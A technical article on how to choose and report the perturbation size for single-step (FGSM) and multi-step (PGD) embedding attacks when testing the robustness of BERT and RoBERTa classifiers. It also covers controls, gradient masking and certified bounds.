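| Source | Norm and ε | What ε covers | Model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miyato and colleagues | L2, 5.0 | One text, normalised embeddings | LSTM | Training, as a regulariser |
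| Zhu and colleagues | L2, 0.15 to 0.6; 0.01 for WNLI | One sequence, or several candidates together | RoBERTa | Training, for accuracy on ordinary text |
| Yang and colleagues | L2, 0.2 | One text | BERT-base, RoBERTa-base | Training, to resist word and character attacks |
| Sajad U P | L2, 0.01 | One batch of 32 | DistilBERT | Training a phishing detector |
| Hoque and colleagues | Sign step, 0.1 | Each coordinate | BanglaBERT, MuRIL, XLM-R | Training a hate-speech detector |
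| Zhang and colleagues | L∞, 0.001 to 0.002 | Each coordinate | BERT-tiny | Proving stability |

None of these works justifies a single standard ε for BERT or RoBERTa. Zhu and colleagues needed values that differ by a factor of 60 between tasks. Miyato and colleagues tuned ε on validation data for each of their two training methods. The best value differed between the methods, but they used 5.0 for their learning curves because it worked well for both. Sajad U P warns that another dataset may require new tuning. Yang and colleagues tried seven values between 0.1 and 1.0 on BERT, compared the accuracy of the resulting models, and preferred the range from 0.1 to 0.4.

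That is a sensible way to choose ε for training, but not for testing robustness. The value that produces the best trained model may be too small to change an ordinary model's predictions, or so large that almost any model would fail. A robustness test needs an external measure of the perturbation's size.

### The length of a token embedding

The size of the perturbation can be compared with the length of the embedding being perturbed. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) reports a mean L2 norm of 1.410 and a standard deviation of 0.191 for BERT-base token embeddings, over 29,528 of the 30,522 vocabulary entries. Dividing 1.41 by √768 gives a typical coordinate size of about 0.05.

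For BERT-base, a sign step is therefore roughly 20ε times as long as a typical embedding. The step has about 20% of the embedding's length at ε = 0.01, the same length at ε = 0.05, and almost twice the length at ε = 0.1.

An embedding's length also depends on how common the token is. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models (2020)* groups BERT's vocabulary by frequency and reports a mean norm of 0.95 for the hundred most frequent words, 1.04 for the next four hundred, 1.22 for ranks 500 to 5,000, and 1.45 for rarer words. Hadfield's average is close to the figure for rarer words because most vocabulary entries are rare. Running text consists largely of common words, so its average is lower. A sign step of 0.01 is 29% as long as a very common word's embedding and 19% as long as a rare word's.

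None of the works discussed here gives the corresponding figure for RoBERTa-base, and BERT's figure is a poor substitute because the two models learned separate embedding tables over different vocabularies. A tester can measure it in a few lines:

```
W    = model.get_input_embeddings().weight
rows = W[ids]          # ids: every ordinary token in the test texts
L    = square root of the mean squared length of the rows
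c    = L / sqrt(768)   # typical size of one coordinate
```

Taking one row of the embedding table per occurrence, instead of one per vocabulary entry, weights each word by how often it appears in the texts. The tester should measure the fine-tuned model's table, since fine-tuning can change it.

The published values look quite different when compared with the length of the embeddings. The table below assumes one token per word. Every row except the one for Miyato and colleagues also assumes that embeddings have BERT-base's average length.

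| Setting | Perturbation as a share of embedding length |
|---|---|
| Sajad U P, email of 256 tokens | 0.04% |
| Yang and colleagues, average film review | 0.9% |
| Miyato and colleagues, average film review | 2% |
| Yang and colleagues, average news item | 2.2% |
| Hoque and colleagues, any text | 200% |

The settings of 5.0 and 0.2 differ by a factor of 25, but on film reviews they differ by little more than a factor of two once each is divided by the length of the embeddings. The settings of 0.1 and 0.01 differ by a factor of 10, but by a factor of several thousand relative to embedding length. These are rough estimates because DistilBERT and the Bengali models may have longer or shorter embeddings than BERT-base, but no plausible difference in length would close the gap between 0.1 and 0.01.

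Zhu and colleagues used a relative size when measuring robustness, but not when training for it. They set ε to 0.01‖X‖, where ‖X‖ is the L2 length of all the text's token embeddings taken together. In BERT-base, a sign step of the same L2 length would have an ε of about 0.0005.

### Why Miyato and colleagues normalised the embeddings

The figure of 2% for Miyato and colleagues follows from the way they prepared their embeddings. They replaced each word's vector vₖ with

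v̄ₖ = (vₖ − E(v)) / √Var(v)

where E(v) = Σ fⱼvⱼ and Var(v) = Σ fⱼ(vⱼ − E(v))². Here fⱼ is the frequency of word j in the training texts, and the formula applies to each coordinate separately. Over running text, every coordinate then has mean 0 and variance 1. A text of n words with D coordinates each has a length of about √(nD). Their average film review had 239 words with 256 coordinates each, which gives a length of 247, and 5.0 is 2% of that.

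The normalisation prevents a model from weakening the perturbation by learning longer embeddings. If ε stayed at 5.0 while the embeddings became three times as long, the perturbation would be a third as large relative to them, and the adversarial loss could fall without the model responding any more smoothly to text.

FreeLB, like most methods for BERT, perturbs embeddings without normalising them, so adversarial training can lengthen the embeddings and weaken the effect of a fixed ε. If it does, the trained model will look more robust than an ordinary BERT at equal ε for that reason alone. Measuring the embedding length L separately for each model shows whether this has happened.

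Two other papers tie the perturbation to the scale of the embeddings. With normalised embeddings, *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training (2017)* sets ε = α√D, where D is the number of embedding coordinates in the whole sentence and α is a scale factor. Long and short sentences therefore receive the same perturbation relative to the size of their embeddings. At α = 1 the perturbation is about as long as the sentence's embeddings, which the paper warns could change the meaning.

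*DeBERTa (2020)*, which introduced a successor to BERT and RoBERTa, reports that embedding norms vary between words and between models, and vary more in models with billions of parameters. It attributes some instability in adversarial training to this variation. Its remedy is to normalise the word embeddings before perturbing them.

### The distance to another token

To judge whether a perturbation is large enough to affect which word an embedding represents, a tester can measure the distance from each token's embedding to that of the nearest other token in the vocabulary. The embedding's length gives only a sense of scale.

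Zhang and colleagues computed this distance in the L∞ norm for all 30,522 tokens of BERT-tiny. The L∞ distance between two tokens is the largest difference between their embeddings in any one coordinate, so an L∞ box around one token contains the other only if ε is at least that large.

| Share of tokens with a nearest neighbour at or within this distance | L∞ distance |
|---|---|
| Closest pair | 0.030 |
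| 10% | 0.072 |
| 25% | 0.093 |
| 50% | 0.106 |
| 75% | 0.119 |
| 90% | 0.134 |

Their ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the smallest distance between rows of the embedding table and 1% to 2% of the median distance. However, they describe their perturbation as "post-embedding". If layer normalisation is applied between the embedding table and the perturbation, it changes the scale, and these percentages don't hold exactly.

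The median distance between token embeddings is a safer guide to perturbation size than the minimum. BERT's vocabulary includes reserved entries that never occur in text, and a single pair of unusual entries can determine the minimum for the whole table.

These BERT-tiny distances do not apply to BERT-base, which has 768 coordinates per token instead of 128 and learned a different embedding table. A tester can compute the distances for any model by comparing each row of its table with every other row, a few hundred rows at a time to save memory. It makes sense to leave out the reserved entries and to compute both L∞ and L2 distances, since the nearest token under one norm may not be the nearest under the other.

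Even with a large ε, the attack is very unlikely to land exactly on another token's embedding, because a sign step moves every coordinate by the full ε. *SemRoDe (2024)*, a paper on training against word substitutions, describes a substitution as adding a large shift whose size depends on the pair of words. It gives 0.5 as the usual perturbation in adversarial training and calls that small by comparison.

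The size could also be based on how far ordinary noise, such as typos and swapped words, shifts the embeddings. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, used an L∞ box around the embeddings when fine-tuning models on small datasets. To motivate the box, they plotted sentence embeddings of questions from the TREC dataset, along with versions containing altered characters or words. The altered versions fell inside ellipses drawn around the originals.

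The plot cannot supply a value for ε. It reduces each sentence to two dimensions, so two points that are close in the plot can be far apart in the dimensions it leaves out. It also shows one vector per sentence, while ε limits the change in each coordinate of each token. ε cannot bound some kinds of noise at all. For example, a typo can make the tokenizer split one word into three pieces. The two texts then have different numbers of tokens, so their embeddings cannot be compared position by position. Cohen and colleagues handle such typos separately, by training on actual character edits.

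### What layer normalisation does to a perturbation

Layer normalisation, which BERT and RoBERTa apply before the encoder, changes how much effect a given ε has.

Subtracting the mean cancels any shift common to all 768 coordinates at one position, so the gradient entries at that position must sum to zero. The entries of an L2 gradient step also sum to zero at each position, so subtracting the mean leaves the step unchanged.

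Subtracting the mean from a sign step can shorten it. Suppose an embedding had four coordinates and the gradient was (0.3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1). With ε = 0.01, the sign step is (0.01, −0.01, −0.01, −0.01), which has a mean of −0.005. Subtracting this mean leaves (0.015, −0.005, −0.005, −0.005) and removes a quarter of the step's squared length. The reduction is usually smaller over 768 coordinates, because it depends on the imbalance between positive and negative signs. If 60% are positive and 40% negative, the step loses 4% of its squared length.

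The tester can also use the zero sum to check the code. If the gradient entries at one position do not add up to zero, apart from rounding error, the tester has probably taken the gradient at the wrong place, such as after the normalisation.

The model next divides by the standard deviation σ of the summed vector. A sign step of 0.01 therefore moves a normalised coordinate by about 0.2 if σ is 0.05, but only about 0.1 if σ is 0.1. The same ε can thus be mild for one model and severe for another, even when both have 768 coordinates and similar accuracy.

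Suppose we multiply BERT's token, position and segment tables by ten and change nothing else. The summed vector and σ both become ten times as large, so dividing by σ cancels the change. (The code adds a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, but this hardly matters here.) The rescaled model gives every text the same scores as the original, but all its flip thresholds are ten times as high. An absolute ε therefore partly reflects the arbitrary scale of the embeddings.

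Dividing ε by the length of the token embeddings removes this factor of ten, but relative size is also an imperfect measure. The model adds the same segment vector to every token of a single review, so we could subtract a constant vector from every token embedding and add it to the segment vector without changing any score. This would change the length of the token embeddings, and so the relative size of the perturbation. The issue arises in BERT-base. Hadfield found that its token embeddings share a common component, and that removing it lowers the figure of 1.410 to 1.176.

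Normalisation also limits the effect of a very large ε. Let z be the vector after subtracting the mean and dividing by σ. Its squared coordinates always sum to 768, an identity that Zhang and colleagues use in their proofs. The length of z is therefore fixed at about 27.7, and a perturbation can only change its direction.

Multiplying the summed vector by a constant does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the summed vector. An L2 gradient step at one token rotates the mean-subtracted sum by an angle whose tangent is r, where r is the length of the step divided by the length of the mean-subtracted sum.

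| Step length relative to the summed vector | Rotation |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6° |
| 20% | 11° |
| 100% | 45° |
| 200% | 63° |

An L2 step of any length rotates the vector by at most 90°. Increasing ε from 1% to 20% makes the rotation about twenty times as large, but increasing it from 200% to 4,000% adds only about 25°. At such large values of ε, the vector retains little of the original word, so a wrong prediction is weak evidence of how robust the classifier is near the original text.

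The analysis above averages over coordinates, and the two models may distribute their values quite differently. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings (2020)* ran 10,000 sentences from each of two datasets through BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. In BERT-base, coordinate 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of the vectors. In RoBERTa-base, coordinate 588 always had the highest value, and coordinate 77 had the lowest in 88% of the vectors.

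Those measurements show that a few coordinates can be far larger than the rest. Where that happens, the large coordinates raise σ and weaken a sign step's effect on the others. However, the measurements come from layers above the input, so they do not give σ for the first normalisation.

### Flip thresholds as a yardstick

Embedding lengths and distances describe the embedding table, whereas flip thresholds describe how the classifier responds to the attack. The distribution of these thresholds shows which values of ε are informative for a given model and test set. If the median threshold is 0.003, almost no inputs will fail at ε = 0.0001 and almost all will fail at ε = 0.1.

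The whole distribution of flip thresholds matters because the robustness ranking of two models can reverse as ε grows. Suppose model A has flip thresholds of 0.001 on 30% of the texts and 0.02 on the rest, while model B has a threshold of 0.005 on every text. Both classify all the unaltered texts correctly. At ε = 0.002, A keeps 70% accuracy and B keeps 100%. At ε = 0.01, A is still at 70%, but B has fallen to 0%. If a paper reported accuracy at only one of these two values, the model that appeared more robust would depend on which value was chosen.

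A flip threshold depends on the attack as well as the text, and a stronger attack may find a lower one. A proof of stability gives a lower bound on the threshold. Zhang and colleagues certified 95 of 100 SST-2 sentences for BERT-tiny at ε = 0.002, using an error term estimated by sampling. If that estimate holds, no perturbation within the box changes those 95 predictions, so their thresholds lie above 0.002 for every attack.

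When comparing training methods, Zhu and colleagues chose ε for each text using something close to a flip threshold. They started slightly above the training limit and lowered ε until a reference model withstood a long multi-step attack, then measured how much each model's loss could rise within the final ε. They kept only texts that every model classified correctly. Because this procedure favours the reference model, they repeated the comparison with a second reference model trained by another method. Setting ε from one model's thresholds and then comparing that model with others introduces the same bias.

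### A sweep in relative units

Since no standard value exists, the tester should run the attack over a wide range of sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale because the right order of magnitude is unknown. Ten linearly spaced values from 0.01 to 0.1 would start with a perturbation 20% as long as the embedding in BERT-base and could miss every informative size.

1. Measure the typical coordinate size c for each model, using the tokens in the test texts, along with the distances from each token to its nearest neighbour.
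2. Choose relative sizes ρ from 0.1% to 200% in steps of roughly two: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and so on. This takes eleven values.
3. Convert each one with ε = ρc for the sign step. With c = 0.05, as in BERT-base, ε runs from 0.00005 to 0.1. For an L2 step, multiply ρ by the length of all the perturbed token embeddings in the text.
4. Compute the gradient once per text and reuse it for every size, since a one-step attack always takes its direction from the original embeddings. Eleven sizes then need one backward pass and twelve forward passes, including the one on the unaltered text.
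5. Record accuracy under attack at each size and the first size at which each prediction flips. Continue to the end of the range after a flip, because a longer step in the same direction can bring the correct label back.
6. Add sizes between the two where accuracy falls most steeply. If accuracy has already collapsed at 0.1%, extend the range downwards.

The smallest steps need 32-bit arithmetic, because bfloat16 would round many of them away.

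A single ε for the whole test set perturbs common words more than rare ones, relative to the norm of their embeddings. A tester could instead set ε for each token in proportion to its embedding's norm. This changes the attack and its flip thresholds, so the tester needs to report which version they used. The single ε is simpler and keeps the usual definition of FGSM.

Comparisons between two models should use the same relative size, ρ = ε/c, and let ε differ. If c is 0.05 in one model and 0.10 in the other, a sign step of 0.01 is a 20% perturbation of the first but only 10% of the second, so the second will probably look more robust. Setting ρ to 20% for both requires steps of 0.01 and 0.02.

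Relative size depends partly on how a model divides its values between the token, position and segment tables, so a comparison of models should include a second check. The tester runs the original and perturbed embeddings through the embedding block, including its layer normalisation, and divides the length of the difference between the two outputs by the length of the original output. If model A is more robust than model B at matched ρ but less robust when this ratio is matched, the ranking depends on the choice of scale.

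A reproducible result might read: "We took a sign step on the token embeddings and held the special tokens fixed. At ε = 0.0025, which is 5% of the typical coordinate size of 0.05, the attack reduced accuracy from 93% to 71%. The median flip threshold was 0.006." (The accuracies and the threshold are invented.) The full curve should accompany the result so that readers who measure perturbation size differently can look up the corresponding ε.

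## Running the test and checking that one step is enough

If FGSM changes a prediction, that prediction is certainly fragile at that ε, but one that survives may still be fragile, because a more thorough search could find a perturbation that a single step misses. The tester therefore has to measure how often the single step changes a prediction, and then how many more predictions a stronger attack changes.

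### The basic experiment

Suppose a test set has 1,000 reviews and the model classifies 930 correctly. The tester attacks those 930 and counts the other 70 as errors at every ε. If 710 reviews are still correct at some ε, accuracy under attack is 710 out of 1,000, or 71%, and the attack success rate is 220 out of 930, or 24%. Papers report both figures, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a result.

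Plotting accuracy under attack against ε, with ε on a logarithmic scale, shows where the model starts to fail and how quickly. The median flip threshold of the correctly classified texts summarizes the curve in one number. The median is safer than the mean because some texts may never flip within the range of the sweep, which leaves them with no threshold to average. The median can still be computed as long as more than half of the texts flip.

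A sweep locates each threshold only to within a factor of about two. The tester can narrow this range by repeatedly trying the logarithmic midpoint between the last size that failed and the first that worked. Five rounds reduce a factor of two to about 2% and need only forward passes.

An accuracy of 71% measured on 1,000 texts has a 95% margin of sampling error of about 3 percentage points either way, and on 100 texts about 9 points. Zhang and colleagues certified 95 of 100 sentences for BERT-tiny, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 89% to 98%.

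Results vary with the training run as well as the choice of test texts. Fine-tuning starts from a randomly initialised output layer and uses the training texts in random order, so two runs can reach the same ordinary accuracy with different decision boundaries. The tester should fine-tune several models with different random seeds, run the whole sweep on each, and report the spread. If the median flip threshold varies by 30% among five copies of BERT, a 20% difference between one BERT and one RoBERTa is not evidence that either architecture is more robust. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026), which attacks several kinds of classifier, gives means and standard deviations over three seeds. Zhang and colleagues used a single training seed in their scaling experiments and list the unmeasured variation between seeds as a limitation.

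### A control with random signs

If the model fails at some ε, the attack may have found a harmful direction, or ε may be so large that almost any change of that size would break the model. To tell these apart, the tester replaces sign(g) with random signs and keeps everything else the same, including ε and the positions the attack may change. Both perturbations then have the same L∞ and L2 norms.

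To first order, FGSM raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). If each δᵢ is instead +ε or −ε at random, each term gᵢδᵢ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the expected change is zero. The terms are independent, so their variances add, and the standard deviation of the total is ε√(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²).

Dividing the FGSM effect by this standard deviation gives the ratio ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the ratio is about √(2n/π). A text of 128 tokens has n = 98,304 coordinates, so the FGSM effect is about 250 times the standard deviation of the random effect. For the seven-token review, it is about 58 times. A random draw exceeds five standard deviations about once in 3.5 million tries, and five standard deviations is only 2% of the FGSM effect on the longer text.

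The ratio falls when a few words dominate the gradient. If the whole gradient lay on one token, only 768 coordinates would matter and the ratio would be about 22. In the worked example with six coordinates, the ratio is only 2.2, which is why 2 of the 64 sign patterns could flip the prediction. The tester already has the gradient, so they can compute the actual ratio for each text with one line of code.

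Because BERT's loss is curved, random-sign perturbations can raise it on average. The expected second-order change is ε²/2 times the sum of the loss's second derivatives in each coordinate. This term grows with the square of ε, so it is negligible for small steps and can dominate for large ones.

Suppose a model has 93% accuracy on unaltered text. At ε = 0.0025, FGSM lowers accuracy to 71% while random signs leave it at 93%, so the drop comes from the direction of the step. At ε = 0.1, both perturbations bring accuracy close to chance, so the result is weak evidence about adversarial directions. The useful range of ε is where FGSM lowers accuracy and random signs do not.

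The tester should average the results over perhaps ten random draws per text, because taking the worst of the ten would turn the control into a weak attack. If FGSM does no better than random signs at any ε, the code probably computes the gradient incorrectly. Reversing the step to −ε · sign(g) is another quick check, since the loss should then fall for small ε.

### Published curves

Accuracy curves for one-step attacks on the embeddings of BERT, RoBERTa and newer encoders seem to be scarce. One reason is that papers that perturb embeddings during training often test the resulting models in other ways. Yang and colleagues, for example, tested theirs with attacks that change the text itself.

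The closest published figure for a BERT model comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used a stronger attack than FGSM. They perturbed every token of SST-2 sentences in BERT-tiny within an L∞ limit of 0.002. Random sampling combined with a multi-step gradient attack left 98% of the predictions unchanged. This result covers only one perturbation limit, and BERT-tiny is much smaller than BERT-base.

Testers have no standard curve to compare their results with. The nearest substitute is a copy of the same model, fine-tuned in the ordinary way and tested with the same code.

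### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces FGSM's single step with many smaller ones and recomputes the gradient after each. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, write the L∞ version as

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

where gₜ is the gradient of the loss at xₜ, α is the size of one step, and P returns the result to the allowed region. For embeddings, P clips every coordinate of the perturbation to between −ε and ε:

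```
delta = random values in [-eps, eps] at the allowed positions
repeat 20 times:
    g     = gradient of the loss at E + delta
    delta = delta + (eps / 4) * sign(g * allowed)
    delta = clip(delta, -eps, eps)
    record whether the prediction has changed
```

Image attacks must also keep each pixel in its valid range, but token embeddings have no such range. Zhao and Bagchi used seven steps of ε/4, which total 1.75ε, so a coordinate that starts in the wrong direction can still reverse.

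Turning back matters when the best direction for one coordinate depends on another. Self-attention multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input, so this happens in BERT. Take a score with two input changes a and b:

s = 0.22 − 2a + b(0.5 − 12a)

The attacker wants the score s below zero and may change each input by at most 0.1. At the start, the slope of s is −2 for a and 0.5 for b, so FGSM sets a = 0.1 and b = −0.1. But once a is 0.1, the slope for b is −0.7, so lowering b raises s. FGSM ends at s = 0.09, and the prediction does not change.

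PGD, starting from zero with steps of 0.025, also lowers b at first. By the third step the slope for b has changed sign, so PGD starts raising b. At the sixth step it reaches a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, where s = −0.015 and the prediction has flipped. Both attacks stayed within the same limit.

FGSM and PGD agree exactly for a linear score. The gradient's signs are the same everywhere, so every PGD step moves in the same direction until clipping stops it at the point FGSM reached. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) for logistic regression fell from 0.904 to 0.864, 0.816 and 0.758 as ε rose from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.1. FGSM and PGD gave identical figures to four decimal places. The paper cautions that such close agreement does not prove that the attack is the best possible,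 or certify the model.

A convolutional network for handwritten digits behaved differently in *Evasion Attacks* (2026). The network had 98.6% accuracy on unaltered digits.

| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% |

At ε = 0.02, one FGSM step is enough for almost any purpose. At ε = 0.10, FGSM missed more than a third of the errors that PGD caused. Accuracy under PGD fell to 32.5% at ε = 0.15 and 0.4% at ε = 0.30.

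### Signs that FGSM is failing

Some gap between the attacks is normal at large ε, so its size and shape matter. *SORA* (2026) compares image classifiers trained in different ways, including one trained on FGSM examples and another on ten-step PGD examples. The table gives their accuracy under each attack.

| ε | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under FGSM | PGD-trained, under PGD |
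|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.2% | 0.2% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| 5/255 | 91.3% | 0.04% | 64.1% | 63.1% |
| 9/255 | 58.1% | 0.04% | 50.9% | 45.9% |
| 13/255 | 49.3% | 0.07% | 40.7% | 30.3% |
| 17/255 | 41.2% | 0.04% | 31.5% | 17.0% |

The PGD-trained model's gap widens gradually, from 0.4 to 14.5 points, as the loss becomes less linear over longer steps. The FGSM-trained model has almost no robustness at any ε in the table, but a tester who ran only FGSM at 5/255 would report 91%.

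Its FGSM curve also rises, from 38% at 3/255 to 91% at 5/255. True robustness cannot increase with ε, because an attacker with a larger allowance may still use a smaller perturbation. A rising curve means that the attack is getting worse at finding existing errors. The tester can correct the curve by counting a text as broken at every ε above its flip threshold, but the raw curve belongs in the results too, because the correction hides evidence that the attack weakens at larger ε.

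BERT and RoBERTa can fail in a similar way. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports that single-step training of both models collapsed on a set of toxic comments after one to three epochs.

Gradient masking occurs when the gradient at the input gives no useful direction, even though nearby inputs change the prediction. For example, a classifier might round every embedding coordinate to the nearest 0.01 before using it. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and FGSM does nothing at any ε. A perturbation of 0.05 would still pass through the rounding almost unchanged and could flip the label.

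Zhao and Bagchi cite *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) among the works that record how later attacks broke many published defences. *Evasion Attacks* illustrates why such defences can look good at first. Reducing the precision of the pixel values raised accuracy on PGD images at ε = 0.15 from 32.5% to 46.6%, but the study applied this step to images it had already perturbed. An attacker who knew about the step could design the perturbation to survive it.

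An ordinarily fine-tuned BERT has no such defence, but its gradients can round to zero on confident predictions, which causes a milder version of the problem. With two classes, the tester can avoid this by differentiating the score gap (the wrong class's score minus the correct one's) instead of the loss, which removes the wrong class's small probability as a factor in the gradient. The two gradients should have the same signs, so widespread disagreement points to a numerical fault. With three or more classes, the signs can differ without any fault, and the tester should use the gap to each wrong class in turn.

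*Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020), a paper on training image classifiers, reports two further checks. PGD reduced the model's accuracy to zero at large ε, and the average loss under FGSM rose steadily as ε increased.

Both checks also work for BERT if applied with care. At a large enough ε, an attacker could replace the embeddings of one review with those of any other review that has the same number of tokens. Some of those reviews get the opposite label, so a perturbation that flips the prediction must exist. If accuracy under PGD is still above zero at that ε, PGD has failed to find it. FGSM need not reduce accuracy to zero, because layer normalisation limits the effect of a longer step in one direction. For the same reason, a loss curve that flattens once the step is longer than the embedding is less worrying than one that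 dips when the step is only 1% of the embedding's length.

The random-sign control can also expose masking. If random signs flip predictions that FGSM leaves intact at the same ε, the gradient points the wrong way for those texts. Zhao and Bagchi also ran AutoAttack on two of their image datasets. AutoAttack is a set of four attacks, one of which uses random search instead of gradients. The comparison between their FGSM-trained and PGD-trained models gave much the same result as it had under PGD.

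### How closely one step matches many

Yang and colleagues made the most direct comparison on text. They computed a single-step and a multi-step perturbation of the embeddings for each of 1,000 IMDB test reviews and counted the coordinates on which the two had the same sign. The signs agreed on over 90% of coordinates, both for a model with ordinary fine-tuning and for one trained on multi-step perturbations. The result held across ten epochs of training.

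That is encouraging for FGSM, which uses only the signs. But the measurement concerns the direction of the perturbation, and the paper does not use it to compare how many predictions each attack flipped. At one token per word, a 10% disagreement covers about 20,000 coordinates in an average IMDB review.

How much those coordinates matter depends on the size of their gradients. Suppose the multi-step signs are right and one step gets 10% of them wrong. If the wrong coordinates have gradients of typical magnitude, the single step achieves 80% of the possible first-order effect, because each wrong sign cancels the contribution of a right one. If they are the 10% with the smallest gradients in magnitude, and the gradient's entries follow a normal distribution, it achieves about 98%. The second case seems closer to the truth, since small gradient entries can change sign more easily than large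 ones, but sign agreement alone can't confirm this.

Yang and colleagues also used L2 steps and did not project the perturbed embedding back into a region of fixed size. Their training method uses perturbations of around 1% of the embedding's length on film reviews. The gradient is unlikely to change much over such a short distance, so their result gives no reason to trust a sign step 20% as long as the embedding.

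Zhao and Bagchi compared FGSM with seven-step PGD at several values of ε, using a Swin transformer image classifier and the Caltech256 photographs. As ε rose, the two attacks' perturbations pointed in less similar directions, and the loss from FGSM became a smaller fraction of the loss from PGD. The attacks were still close at ε = 4 and 8 on the 255-level pixel scale. Zhao and Bagchi trained a separate model for each ε on FGSM examples of that size, so the trend combines the effect of a longer step with differences between models.

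The two studies are compatible. One step resembles many steps when the perturbation is small, and the resemblance fades as it grows. Neither study gives the size at which one step stops being adequate for an ordinary BERT or RoBERTa, so the tester has to find it for the model under test:

1. Draw about 200 correctly classified texts at random and choose three sizes: the median flip threshold under FGSM, half of it and double it.
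2. Run PGD for 20 steps from the original embeddings and from four random starting points. Count a text as broken if any run flips it at any step, or if FGSM does.
3. Double the number of steps. If accuracy falls again, PGD has not converged either, and needs more steps or more starting points.
4. Compare the combined accuracy with that of FGSM on the same texts. If FGSM missed only 2 flips out of 200, one step is enough at that size. If it missed 40, the FGSM figure overstates robustness by 20 points.

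This check takes 60,000 backward passes before any doubling, whereas the full FGSM sweep over 1,000 texts takes 1,000. The main reason to use FGSM is that this lower computation makes it practical to sweep many texts and seeds. Running PGD on a sample then shows which of the sweep's results to trust.

### How straight the loss is along the step

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption behind the linear explanation of adversarial examples. They studied image networks built from operations such as ReLU, which outputs zero for negative values and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear within each of many regions of its input space, and its slope changes at the borders between them. Their algorithm finds every border that a given straight line crosses.

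They drew a line from each image to its FGSM-perturbed version, which the network classified differently. The line crossed many regions, whereas both ends would lie in the same region if the linear explanation were literally true. It also tended to cross more regions than a line of the same length in a random direction. For one set of ordinarily trained networks, the median ratio of the first count to the second was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

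Crossing many borders would not matter if the slope hardly changed at each one, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average error was more than 250%. They concluded that assuming a constant slope is a poor approximation in the direction where FGSM relies on it.

The large gradient errors in image networks are strong evidence against the claim that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear, but weaker evidence against FGSM as an attack. If every entry of the gradient became 3.5 times as large along the line, the error would be 250% but no sign would change. FGSM would predict the rise in the loss badly but still move every coordinate in the right direction. So these errors do not contradict the high sign agreement that Yang and colleagues found for text.

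BERT has no exactly linear regions to count, because softmax and layer normalisation are curved everywhere. A tester can still measure how well the step's direction holds up by computing the gradient at, say, a quarter, a half, three quarters and the end of the FGSM step. At each point, the useful quantity is

Σ gᵢ(t) · sign(gᵢ(0)) / Σ |gᵢ(t)|

where gᵢ(0) is the gradient's entry for coordinate i at the original text and gᵢ(t) is its entry at the later point. The result is 1 if every sign still holds and 0 if the direction no longer has any first-order effect. Unlike a plain count of signs, it gives more weight to the coordinates that matter more. If the gradient changes from (0.3, −0.1, 0.02) to (0.3, −0.1, −0.02), a third of the signs have changed, but the result is still 0.90. Four extra backward passes per text are enough to show roughly where along the step the direction goes stale.

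### Upper and lower bounds on the robust radius

A text's robust radius is the largest ε at which no perturbation within the limit changes the prediction. An attack that succeeds at ε = 0.006 proves that the radius is below 0.006, so every flip threshold is an upper bound on the radius. PGD can lower this bound but cannot show that it has found the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation up to some ε can change the prediction.

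In *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues published what they believed to be the first certification method for transformers. For every value inside the network, the method computes two linear functions of the perturbed embeddings, one that stays below the value and one that stays above it throughout the allowed region. It carries these bounds from layer to layer. If the lower bound on the correct class's lead is positive at the output, the prediction cannot change. Repeating the calculation for different values of ε finds the largest perturbation size that the method can certify.

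Self-attention makes this difficult because it multiplies two values that both vary. Suppose x lies between a and A, and y between b and B. Since (x − a)(y − b) cannot be negative,

xy ≥ bx + ay − ab

which is a linear lower bound on a product. Its error can be as large as (A − a)(B − b), the product of the two ranges. The errors accumulate over thousands of products per layer and widen the ranges that the next layer has to deal with.

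Shi and colleagues trained small sentiment classifiers from scratch and tested them by perturbing one word at a time. To get upper bounds, they tried every word in the vocabulary and took the closest one that changed the label. The table gives average radii over ten test examples per model.

| Dataset and layers | L∞ certified | L∞ upper bound | L2 certified | L2 upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
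| Yelp, 1 | 0.043 | 0.155 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.013 | 0.161 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.006 | 0.187 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 | 0.036 | 0.111 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 | 0.024 | 0.105 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 | 0.014 | 0.101 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

The upper bounds barely change with depth, while the certified radii on Yelp shrink about sevenfold between one layer and three. The proofs become looser with depth, and the deeper models are probably not much more fragile. For the three-layer Yelp model, the true L∞ radius could lie anywhere between 0.006 and 0.187, a factor of about 30. A gradient attack on the embeddings could lower the upper bound because it is not limited to the embeddings of real words.

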